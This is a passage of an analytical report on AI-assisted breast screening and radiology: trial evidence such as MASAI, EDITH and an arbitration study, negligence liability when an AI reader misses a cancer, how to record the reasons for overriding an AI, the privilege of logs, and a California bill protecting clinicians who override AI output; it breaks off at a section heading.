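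Readers found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round would probably have caught many of the other extra cancers, in which case the women were diagnosed a year or two earlier. Some may have been overdiagnosed, and longer follow-up should show how many.

MASAI is nonetheless a serious challenge to the argument for blind reading. According to Lehnen and colleagues, its designers showed radiologists the AI's output to create a "beneficial bias", making them more relaxed about low scores and more alert to high ones. On the whole, this seems to have worked. But the trial had no group in which the AI's output stayed hidden, so we cannot tell whether hiding it would have done better or worse. The trial does show that the whole AI-supported procedure performed at least as well as two readers without AI.

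The package is weakest when a cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and that radiologist knows the score. How often this happens depends on the software version. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist. An update that raised this share would be just as easy to install and probably harder to notice.

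### EDITH and the UK position

A British trial called EDITH now tests AI on both sides of the human read. It began recruiting in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts it at nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), each of about 30 centres will use one AI tool, chosen at random, and will run all three arms:

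- **Control.** Two people read each mammogram.
- **AI after the reader.** The AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the first may have missed.
- **AI before the readers.** The AI rates the likelihood of cancer and the readers see the rating. One person reads if it is low and two if it is high. A very high score always leads to arbitration.

The trial randomises by clinic day, so all women who attend a clinic on the same day go into the same arm. People arbitrate disagreements in every arm. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the researchers hope to detect an increase of at least one cancer found per 1,000 women, and they will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000.

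EDITH can show whether either use of AI finds more cancers than two people do in ordinary NHS work. It is less well suited to showing whether blinding readers to the AI's results matters. The researchers will compare each AI arm with the control arm, not with the other AI arm, and the two AI arms differ in both how many people read the mammograms and what those readers see. The same centres also run every arm. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a run-in period in which readers get used to looking at AI results, so those in the AI-after arm will know something about how the software tends to behave. The first results will also come before the count of interval cancers, which needs another three years, so they will not settle the argument about overdiagnosis.

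According to the University of Glasgow, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, still did not recommend AI in the NHS breast programme in March 2026, as it considered the evidence too limited and too weak. The committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) predates the results of MASAI and GEMINI. In *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022), the committee's staff warned that the wrong systems could increase the harms of screening. The programme's rules also require two human readers, according to Kelly and colleagues.

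### When the AI replaced the reader and missed the cancer

Suppose an NHS trust has replaced its second readers with AI. A radiologist reads a woman's mammogram as normal, the AI scores it just below the cut-off, and the woman gets the all-clear. Eighteen months later she has cancer, and experts can see a mass on the old images.

Under the previous arrangement, a second employee would have read those images, and the trust would have had to pay if that person had been careless. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense. The woman can still sue over the radiologist's read, which a court would judge much as the court in *Penney* judged the screeners' work. Knowing that the AI would look next does not excuse a poor read. But if the radiologist's mistake was understandable, the woman has to show that someone else was at fault.

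The trust cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the second read was the manufacturer's job, because its duty to the patient is non-delegable. But that duty is only to take care, so if the trust chose a well-tested tool, set it up sensibly and monitored it, she may be unable to prove a breach, even where a human who missed the same mass would have been negligent. Her lawyers would argue that the programme offers two competent reads, and that a court should compare the second with what a competent screener would have reported, whether a human or AI made it. The point is untested in England. If the trust's argument succeeded, replacing a reader with AI would remove one of the patient's routes to compensation.

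Her lawyers have reason to examine the cut-off score, because a person chose it. Eight of the 13 cancers that the software missed in the German study had scored 9, one point below the score that would have triggered a consensus meeting. When Kelly and colleagues switched on Google's software at two London services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, and after about two weeks they made it less sensitive. A trust may have good reasons to do the same, but each such change risks missing more cancers in order to reduce unnecessary recalls. Under *Bolitho*, the trust's experts would have to show that somebody weighed the two.

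The trust would also have to defend the workflow. Outside a trial, the trust would have replaced a reader against the programme's rules and without the screening committee's support. Experts could cite MASAI in its defence, but MASAI tested a different arrangement. EDITH centres could defend theirs more easily because they have ethics approval and a protocol, and women can opt out. However, women are promised in the participant sheet "final decisions about cancer detection made by at least two human experts", yet in the AI-before arm a woman with a low rating gets the all-clear after only one person has looked. If that person missed her cancer, she could fairly say she had expected two people to look.

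The radiologist decided before seeing any AI output, so it should be clear which mistakes were the radiologist's and which were the AI's, provided the trust has kept the AI's score and the cut-off.

The claim against the trust could fail on causation. The woman must show that a second human reader would probably have caught the cancer and that arbitration would then have led to a recall. At the 75% catch rate and 0.3 correlation used earlier, a second reader catches 52.5% of the cancers the first one missed, barely more likely than not. If the correlation is above one-third, the figure drops below half. Her case is weaker still because the AI also missed the cancer, which suggests that it was hard to detect. In the German study, with the 30 hidden cancers added, a second radiologist would have caught only about four of the 34 cancers that the first radiologist and the AI both missed.

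Courts consider the individual case as well as averages, and a mass that every expert can see is more obvious than a typical miss. If most of a blind panel of screeners recalled the patient, the trust would find it hard to argue that the reader it removed would have made no difference.

If the woman won her claim, the trust would pay. The University of Warwick says EDITH's sponsors have insurance, but the participant sheet contains no promise of compensation without proof of fault. A service that adds AI as a third reader avoids most of this argument, since the woman still gets both human reads.

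## Settling disagreements between the professional and the AI

Two human readers who disagree about a mammogram can discuss the case, but neither can discuss it with software. A service that uses AI as a reader therefore has to settle in advance who decides when the AI and a human reader disagree.

### Who decides, and what they see

| Rule | Who decides | What they see | Do they know which opinion is the AI's? |
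|---|---|---|---|
| First reader decides | The person who disagreed with the AI | Their own decision and the AI's marks | Yes |
| Third reader decides | One new reader | The images and usually both opinions | Usually |
| Consensus meeting | Two or more readers | The images, any earlier mammograms and both opinions | Usually |
| Automatic recall | Nobody | Nothing | Does not apply |

English breast screening services used third readers and consensus meetings to settle disagreements between readers long before AI. Of the 46 centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which covers 2012 to 2014, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Some centres also arbitrated cases that the readers had agreed to recall, to keep recall rates down, though according to European Commission guideline text, there is a lack of published studies on discussing such cases.

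Letting the first reader settle the disagreement is quick, but it requires people to judge their own work. The veterinary radiologists who decided before seeing the AI output changed only about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with. A third reader has no earlier decision to defend. Hall (2026) describes a third-reader "Safeguard Review", in which a breast imaging expert checks mammograms that the AI flagged as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall.

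Automatic recall removes the human decision, but a service can limit it to the AI's most confident results. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a test of this on 41,469 past mammograms. The AI decided whether to recall the patient when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest.

### The Nature Cancer study

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested consensus decisions using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They kept 45,602, and most of the exclusions were images that the AI could not process. For each woman, they set up two versions of double reading. One used the decisions that two human readers had made at the time. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's software.

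Whenever either version called for arbitration, two of the study's 22 NHS readers decided the case afresh. This happened 3,449 times for the all-human version and 5,283 times for the AI version. Each pair first looked at the current images and any earlier mammograms. In the AI cases, the pair then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks together, so they always knew which opinion came from software.

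Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many missed at the original screening. With the AI, sensitivity was 49.2% and specificity 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% with two people. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI version if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. It passed easily, and the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. Five points is a very loose margin for specificity, because a drop that large would have more than doubled the number of healthy women recalled. Warren and colleagues accept that they could have set a tighter margin.

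The AI halved the number of ordinary human reads, or cut it by 46% if we include the women whose images it could not process. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Kelly and colleagues modelled a rise of 60% across five services.

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. On that assumption, their counts seem to give a saving of about a third, close to the 32% in Kelly and colleagues' simulation. The saving is large either way, since each extra arbitration would have to take as long as 25 single reads to cancel it. Finding staff to arbitrate may be harder, because radiographers at some services read mammograms but do not settle disagreements.

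### Cancers that the AI flagged and people dismissed

The arbiters overruled the AI's flag on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within the 39 months. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 appeared between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round. The arbiters also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags, or 74%. About one in 26 of the flags they overruled was therefore for a woman with one of these cancers.

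The arbiters dismissed only 13 of about 330 AI flags on cancers that the original screening had found. The AI had also flagged roughly 105 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, but the arbiters dismissed 80 of those flags (76%). That was almost exactly the rate for healthy women, so arbitration barely separated these harder cases from false alarms.

Most of the AI's apparent advantage disappeared as a result. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between rounds, compared with 15% for two people. After arbitration, those figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. Kelly and colleagues' 17.7% gain in detection also came from a model without real arbiters. With real arbiters, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women using the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

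Not all 93 dismissals were mistakes. Experts had marked the site of the cancer, or the place where it later appeared, for 84 of the women:

- In 24 women the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20 it had marked the cancer and other places too.
- In four, who had more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36 it had not marked the cancer correctly, so the arbiters may have had good reason to reject the mark.

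Earlier mammograms probably influenced the arbiters too. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arbitrations. Google's software does not analyse earlier images, so the arbiters may have dismissed some of its flags because they could see that the area had not changed. In Aberdeen, the panel that reviewed the AI's extra flags for de Vries and colleagues gave lack of change as the reason for 54% of its dismissals.

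Recalling every woman flagged by the first reader or the AI would have been a poor solution. At Warren and colleagues' two centres, it would have meant recalling about 117 more women with cancer and about 3,860 more healthy women, or 33 unnecessary recalls for each extra woman with cancer. Follow-up tests would also have missed some of the tumours. Automatically recalling only women with the highest-confidence flags might offer a better trade-off. Warren and colleagues suggest this, along with showing arbiters a confidence value for each mark, which the software did not do.

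### Does it matter who raised the flag?

The best trial evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD in Sweden. Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion decided what to do about positive findings. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared what happened to flags from different readers. De Vries and colleagues' figures from Aberdeen are similar for flags that came only from the AI:

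| Who raised the flag | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only, Sweden | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only, Sweden | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| AI only, Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |

The Swedish panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when the flag came from a radiologist, yet it found twice as many cancers among the women flagged only by the AI. This looks like distrust of the software, but it could also happen if the panel recalled only the women with the most alarming AI flags. Many of those women would have cancer even if the panel was right to dismiss the rest. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' caveat that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Following up the women whose flags the panel dismissed should help settle the question.

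The panel may also have given too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. It recalled 57% of the women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, and only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 39% of the women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, and 25% of those recalled had cancer.

Some tools deserve less trust. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a trial in Aberdeen on nearly 10,000 mammograms in which the AI alone flagged 1,135 cases. Radiologists recalled one of those women, and she did not have cancer. The 139 cases that only radiologists flagged included eight cancers. How often a tool flags cases probably matters too. The German alert system raised alerts in fewer than 1% of screenings, and radiologists accepted nearly half of them, while in Aberdeen the AI alone flagged 12% of the women.

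*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment on whether second readers decide differently when they know if the first reader was an AI or a radiologist. Four radiologists served as second readers. Each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, with boxes showing what the first reader had marked. The first reader was the AI in about half the cases and a radiologist in the rest. The researchers revealed which it was in half the cases and hid it in the others. All the boxes looked alike, and the second reader's decision was final.

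Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases (84 of 440) when they knew whether the first reader was AI or human, and in 13.6% (60 of 440) when they did not. Both totals include cases in which the first reader made no error. The abstract attributes the improvement to disclosing that the first reader was AI, but the results section pools AI and human first readers, so disclosure may have made the radiologists more careful with both.

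Disclosing a flag's source had no clear effect on how often second readers rejected correct AI flags. They rejected 13, seven with the source disclosed and six with it hidden, but none of the cancers that a human first reader had marked. The numbers are small, but the six rejections with the source hidden suggest that distrust of AI is not the whole explanation. The AI may mark fainter signs of cancer, often alongside false ones. If so, hiding the source from arbiters would prevent few cancers from being missed, and it would keep useful facts from them, such as whether the software had taken earlier mammograms into account.

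More time and clearer instructions may do more good. The Aberdeen panel had two or three senior readers, who were told to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer. The panel found cancers in 11 women, including four whom arbitration had already cleared and whose cases came back because the AI flagged them. O'Hare reports that Fiona Gilbert, one of Warren's co-authors, expects the arbitration research to help decide how the EDITH trial handles cases that a person considers normal but the AI flags.

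### A correct flag dismissed, and cancer a year later

Suppose an NHS trust uses AI as its second reader. A radiologist clears a 61-year-old woman's mammogram, but the AI marks a small dense area in her left breast and two specks of calcium in her right. Two arbiters compare the images with those from three years earlier, see no change and give her the all-clear. A year later she has cancer in the dense area the AI had marked.

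Like the radiologist in the chest X-ray example, the arbiters have to show that competent readers could have examined the spot and called it normal. Their experts could point out that Warren and colleagues' arbiters were right about 96% of the AI flags they dismissed, but that supports dismissing flags in general rather than this one. If the trust had adopted Aberdeen's instruction to recall women with subtle changes, the arbiters would also have to explain why the dense area was not a subtle change. The court in *Penney* held screeners to a similar rule.

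Her lawyers could also attack the way the trust organised arbitration. The trust could easily defend its decision not to recall every woman the AI flagged, because doing so would have meant 33 unnecessary recalls for each extra woman found to have cancer, and *Bolitho* requires that kind of weighing of risks against benefits. But it would struggle to defend a rule that let the radiologist who had cleared her dismiss the AI's flag without anyone else reviewing it.

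The trust also risks liability if arbitrations more than doubled and it gave the arbiters no extra time. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme* requires services to keep remote readers' workloads acceptable, and her experts could argue that arbiters need the same protection. However, a quick decision can still be careful. The Aberdeen panel settled 63% of the AI's flags within 30 seconds and still found three cancers among them.

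The strength of her case may depend on the file. If it contains only "no recall", nobody can tell whether the arbiters examined the dense area or were distracted by the calcium, and two people may remember the discussion differently. The trust should keep the AI's marks as the arbiters saw them, any earlier images they used, and a written reason for the decision. It should also count how many dismissed flags later prove to be cancer. *Breast screening best practice guidance on leading a breast screening service* expects directors to provide assurance that staff report safety incidents, and a director who never follows up dismissed flags may not recognise such an incident.

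Causation is easier for her to prove than for a woman whose cancer the AI also missed. The AI marked the right place, so a recall would probably have led to more images of that spot and perhaps a biopsy. If it had marked only the calcium in the other breast, she would have to prove that tests prompted by a false mark would have found the real tumour. In either case, as in *Muller*, she may recover very little in damages if the year's delay did not worsen her outcome.

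The trust would pay whether one arbiter or two had dismissed the flag, so the number of arbiters matters more to the arbiters themselves. A single third reader has to defend the decision alone, while each member of a pair can point out that a colleague examined the same spot and agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence if one deferred to the other, so a service may want each arbiter to record a view before they discuss the case.

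## Recording the reasons for an override

Arbiters who write only "no recall" in the file have little to rely on if the woman later turns out to have cancer. Any professional who overrides AI output without giving a reason has the same problem.

Berz (2026) writes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor is not negligent in English law merely for departing from AI advice. But once a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed a tool, Berz would expect a doctor who departs from its output to have a clinical reason. Courts already expect one from doctors who depart from guidelines. A reason the doctor wrote down at the time is much more convincing than one she reconstructs for a trial years later.

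### What a useful record holds

Suppose a 67-year-old man arrives at hospital with sudden weakness in his right arm. His doctors want to give him a clot-dissolving drug, which could kill him if his brain is bleeding. The AI flags a possible bleed on his CT scan, but the radiologist thinks the bright spot is an old calcium deposit. A useful entry has five parts:

| Part of the record | Good entry |
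|---|---|
| AI output and version | Version 4.2 flagged possible bleed, left basal ganglia, score 0.71. |
| Radiologist's finding | 4 mm bright spot at that site. Calcification, not blood. |
| Reason specific to this case | Same size and shape on CT of 12 March 2024. Too dense for fresh blood. No swelling around it. |
| Checks made | Thin slices in three planes, compared with 2024 scan. |
| Follow-up | Phoned stroke team 14:20 and told them about the flag and my reading. Repeat CT at 24 hours, sooner if he worsens. |

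The software can fill in the first row, which leaves the radiologist about 60 words to dictate.

A poor entry for the same scan would be "AI flag noted. Disagree, clinical judgment." It proves that the radiologist saw the flag but gives her expert nothing to defend. With the good entry, the expert can open the 2024 scan and check whether the spot is there. The good entry also protects the patient, because the radiologist can't honestly write it without opening the old scan. If the spot turns out to be a bleed, she can defend herself as the radiologist in *Brady* did, by pointing to the features that supported her diagnosis.

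The reason for an override has to be specific to the patient. "The tool raises a lot of false alarms" may be true, but it would justify dismissing every flag. The radiologist should also record the reason before anyone knows the outcome, because the system logs the time and a late entry looks like an excuse.

### How mock jurors judged an override

The best evidence on how jurors react to an override comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. All 1,334 were adults living in the US, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Each person read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty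 of care.

| Version | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate of 1% given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, false discovery rate of 50% given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist did about 17 percentage points worse when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. This penalty disappeared when the researchers told participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong. In the lung cancer case, the same information removed only about six points of a 13.5-point penalty. If the five groups were about equal in size, those six points could easily be due to chance.

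Bernstein told AJMC that error rates may help because people are prone to "magical thinking about AI". This could explain why the false discovery rate helped the radiologist. It less naturally explains why the false omission rate, the share of cases cleared by the AI that have the disease, also helped. A rate of 1% makes the AI look reliable, so participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

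A low false omission rate can also reflect how rare a disease is rather than how well the software detects it. In breast screening, where about 0.7% of women have cancer, software that cleared every woman without analysing any images would have a false omission rate of 0.7%.

The five versions didn't vary what the radiologist had written in the file, so the experiment can't show whether a good note would have helped. As in the same group's later experiment on reading a scan twice, participants didn't hear experts or deliberate. Real jurors would probably see the bleed on a screen while the patient's expert pointed to it, and they would hear the two sides argue about the error rate. They might have to decide causation and damages as well as breach. As Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), everyone in the study was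 a member of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how English judges would decide.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how jurors divide the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the organisation that deployed it and the AI itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the fault. After the researchers explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim or the user. A doctor could therefore pay for fault that jurors had first assigned to the software.

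### Why most flags are wrong even when the tool is good

The researchers chose the 50% false discovery rate for their experiment. In screening, the real rate is usually much higher. If 10,000 women attend, 70 of them (0.7%) have cancer, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, it flags 63 of the women with cancer and 993 of the 9,930 women without it. That means 94% of its 1,056 flags are wrong.

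If p is the share of people who have the disease, then:

false discovery rate = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − p) + sensitivity × p]

The result depends heavily on p. For the same tool and 10,000 people:

| People with the disease | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 63 | 993 | 94% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 84% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
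| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |

A company that tests its tool on scans of which half show cancer can truthfully report that nine in ten of the tool's flags are right, but a hospital that uses the same tool for screening will find that about one in 17 is right.

Real screening data resemble the top row. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied an open-source model called Mirai to 114,229 mammograms, 0.76% of them from women who had cancer within a year. They were testing whether AI could remove the least suspicious cases from radiologists' lists, so the cases it kept are not quite the same as flags. At one cut-off, it kept 29,009 cases, 97.8% of which had no cancer.

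Jurors need this number because the more familiar ones are misleading. Someone told that a tool is "90% accurate" will probably assume that a flag is 90% likely to be right, and Berz notes that even trained professionals make this kind of mistake. After the patient has become ill, the one correct flag looks like an obvious warning, but if 94% of the tool's flags are wrong, the radiologist would have seen about 16 wrong flags for every correct one.

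The patient's lawyer can reasonably reply that the flag raised the chance of cancer from 0.7% to 6%, more than eightfold. The 94% is also an average over all flags, and those with the highest scores are probably right much more often. Ideally, jurors would hear how often a flag with a similar score proves correct after a radiologist has examined and rejected it. In Warren and colleagues' arbitration study, about one in 26 rejected flags was for a woman who had cancer or later developed it. A hospital that follows up its rejected flags can calculate its own figure.

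### Getting the number into evidence

Jurors aren't allowed to look up the rate, and a lawyer can't simply tell them what it is. In an American trial, the radiologist's lawyers would normally call an expert witness, and the judge would decide whether the calculation was reliable and relevant enough for the jury to hear. The expert could take the tool's sensitivity and specificity from its labelling or from published studies, then adjust for how common the disease is among the hospital's patients. In England, the expert would usually set out the calculation in a written report for the judge.

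The hospital's own figures for the same software version would be harder to challenge. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a draft resolution for the college's council, would have departments test each tool on local data, monitor its accuracy while it is in use, and document the software version.

The patient's lawyer may object that the radiologist didn't know the rate when she dismissed the flag. The rate can still help show how a reasonable radiologist would have treated the flag, because the standard of care is objective. This evidence is more persuasive if the hospital had already told its staff the rate.

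### The risk of keeping a record

Some doctors fear that a record of their disagreement will be used against them. One of the ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about the legal effect of documenting that they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. This fear is reasonable because the patient's lawyers can generally obtain the file. Some hospitals also store AI findings permanently on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a mark that a radiologist dismissed may still be visible on the tumour when expert witnesses review the scan.

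Knowing that a record will be permanent may also change what doctors decide. In a 2023 chest X-ray experiment with sham AI results, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. On the eight false alarms, the five radiologists in the analysis recommended an unnecessary CT 86.0% of the time when told the result would be kept and 80.5% when told it would not, a difference of about two readings in 40. Without AI, they did so 51.4% of the time, so most of the increase occurred even when they expected the AI result not to be kept. The effect of a permanent record might be larger in a real clinic, where patients can sue.

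Deleting the AI output would create a different legal risk. Berz discusses two English cases on missing evidence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court looked more favourably on an employee's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the claimant could not rely on a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital that failed in a duty to log AI output would be closer to the employer in *Keefe*. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for defending a claim over a missed cancer, which may take years to appear.

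A hospital can leave some AI records out of the patient's file. James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, would ask whether the AI output materially informed or documented the clinical decision. By his test, a flag that made a radiologist reopen an old scan should go in the file. Prompts and confidence scores may be useful for audits without belonging there, and he warns that keeping too much creates its own legal risk. Storing the rest in a separate log keeps the file readable but doesn't prevent the patient's lawyers from obtaining the log.

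### Which logs are privileged

A privileged document is one that a party may withhold from the other side. In the United States, state laws protect hospital peer review, and the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects material that a hospital prepares for and reports to a listed patient safety organization. These organizations collect such reports so that hospitals can learn from them.

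| Record | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Override note in the patient's file | Not privileged | Not privileged |
| Automatic log of AI output, version and times | Usually not privileged | Not privileged |
| Routine monitoring report on error rates | Depends on the state and on who prepared it | Not privileged |
| Peer-review committee's discussion of an override | Usually privileged | Not privileged |
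| Analysis prepared for a patient safety organization | Usually privileged | No equivalent rule |
| Report written mainly for an expected lawsuit | Usually privileged | Privileged |

English courts apply the rule in the last row strictly. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow wanted the railway's internal report on the collision that had killed her husband. The board had prepared it partly to improve safety and partly for its lawyers. The House of Lords ordered the board to hand it over because litigation was not its dominant purpose. A trust that investigates a dismissed flag mainly to prevent a repeat should expect to have to disclose its report too.

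American law protects a committee's review from disclosure, but not the facts behind it. If a committee studies 50 overrides, its discussion may be privileged, but the original notes and the software's time stamps are not, even if the committee receives copies. Some states protect much less. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, including many that other states would let a hospital withhold.

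Privilege can also weaken the defence. A hospital that wants jurors to hear its false discovery rate will struggle to rely on a privileged report while withholding the data in it. It would do better to calculate the rate as part of routine monitoring that it is willing to disclose, and leave criticism of individual doctors to the peer-review committee.

### Reasons that explain nothing

Hospitals have long asked doctors to give reasons for overriding prescribing software's warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, with discouraging results. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu. In 38% of cases they chose the option for giving no reason, and in another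 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that the doctor overrode the alert. Few typed anything, and 68% of the typed entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

Many of these doctors had probably made the right decision. Two reviewers judged 79% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, but the reasons the doctors entered didn't show that. The software raised more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient, too many for any doctor to write a thoughtful explanation each time.

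More recent figures are similar. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, most often giving the stock reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions".

Recording a stock reason can be worse than recording none if the reason commits the prescriber to doing something. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 121 overrides in American primary care for which the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". The patients' records showed the monitoring in only 43 cases (35.5%). The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so other prescribers may monitor more often. If one of the other 78 patients came to harm, the patient's lawyer could use the entry to prove that the prescriber knew monitoring was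 necessary.

Free text can work when people have something to say. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients fired 1,243 times, and users typed 98 comments. Some explained that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, and others disagreed with the recommendation. A department would therefore do better to ask for a short written reason in a few important cases than to ask for a menu choice in every case. It should also check a sample of the reasons against the patients' files, as Slight and colleagues did.

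### Explaining agreement as well as disagreement

Suppose a radiologist has to write 60 words to dismiss an AI's flag but can accept it with one click. If she is unsure at the end of a long shift, she may accept the flag to avoid the writing, and a healthy patient may have an unnecessary scan. When the AI has cleared a case, she may ignore a slight doubt for the same reason, which is more dangerous.

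One remedy is to have clinicians record why they accepted an AI output as well as why they rejected one. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol that recommends this and would not count "the system recommended it" as a reason. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), the health lawyer Dan Silverboard gives similar advice. Some medical boards do too, and the American College of Radiology's draft would have departments log acceptances as well as overrides. These recommendations are sensible, but they aren't backed by trials showing that people who must explain their agreement think more independently. The drug-alert evidence suggests that many clinicians would soon enter a stock reason such as "agree with AI".

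That phrase would hurt the radiologist in a claim over a cancer that she and the AI both missed, because it suggests that she relied on the software. "No mass. Dense tissue in upper left breast unchanged since 2022" is about as quick to write and shows that she examined the images herself.

Writing a reason in every case would take too long. Suppose radiologists read the 10,000 mammograms in the earlier example, dismiss 900 of the flags and agree with the AI in the other 9,100 cases. If each reason takes 40 seconds, the dismissals take ten hours to explain and the agreements another 101. A department could require reasons for agreement only when the professional has changed a recorded decision to match the AI, or when agreeing leads to something serious such as surgery. It could also require reasons for a random 2% of the ordinary agreements, which would take about two more hours.

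When a radiologist first reads a scan without AI, most of the remaining explanations are unnecessary, because her locked entry already shows that she did not get her answer from the software. A department that uses AI-first reading has no such entry, so it needs written reasons for agreement more often.

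## Protecting professionals from employers when they override AI

A nurse's written reason for overriding an AI alert may not protect her when her manager sees the override the next morning, even if it can help her defend the decision in court years later. If she could lose shifts, a promotion or her job for overriding alerts, she will probably stop, even if hospital policy allows it. A manager who only checks how often she followed the alerts will also count her correct overrides against her.

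A nurse can get in trouble with her employer for rejecting AI output, but she can also be sued by a patient for accepting it. In most US states, health care providers remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool they are using, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

Nobody seems to have counted how often hospitals discipline staff for overriding AI, but legislators have drafted protections, most notably in two California bills and one federal bill.

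### California AB 2575

Assembly member Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association co-sponsored it. The legislature amended it nine times before passing it on 31 August, so descriptions of the bill often conflict.

Legislators removed one clause that would have required hospitals to tell staff about their right to override a tool. The April version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), covered any override that staff judged appropriate for the patient. Legislators later limited the notice to overrides "necessary to meet the applicable standard of care" or to comply with the law. That wording could have hurt a nurse who made a reasonable judgment call, because her employer could have argued that the override wasn't necessary. The June text in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026)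 deletes the notice, and legislators never restored it. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 2575* (2026), still mentions the notice in a summary, although the final text on the same page omits it.

The final text had two main parts. The first would have banned employers from retaliating against a worker who provides direct patient care "based solely on" her overriding or relying on an AI output. The April version did not include "solely". With that word added, an employer could argue that the ban didn't apply because it had also punished a nurse for being late twice that month.

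Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, use independent judgment and follow their employer's written policies. A hospital could have used that last duty to make staff obey the AI, so the bill excluded any policy that required workers to accept AI output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it.

A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The Commissioner could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, fined the employer or gone to court.

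### The superseding-cause clause

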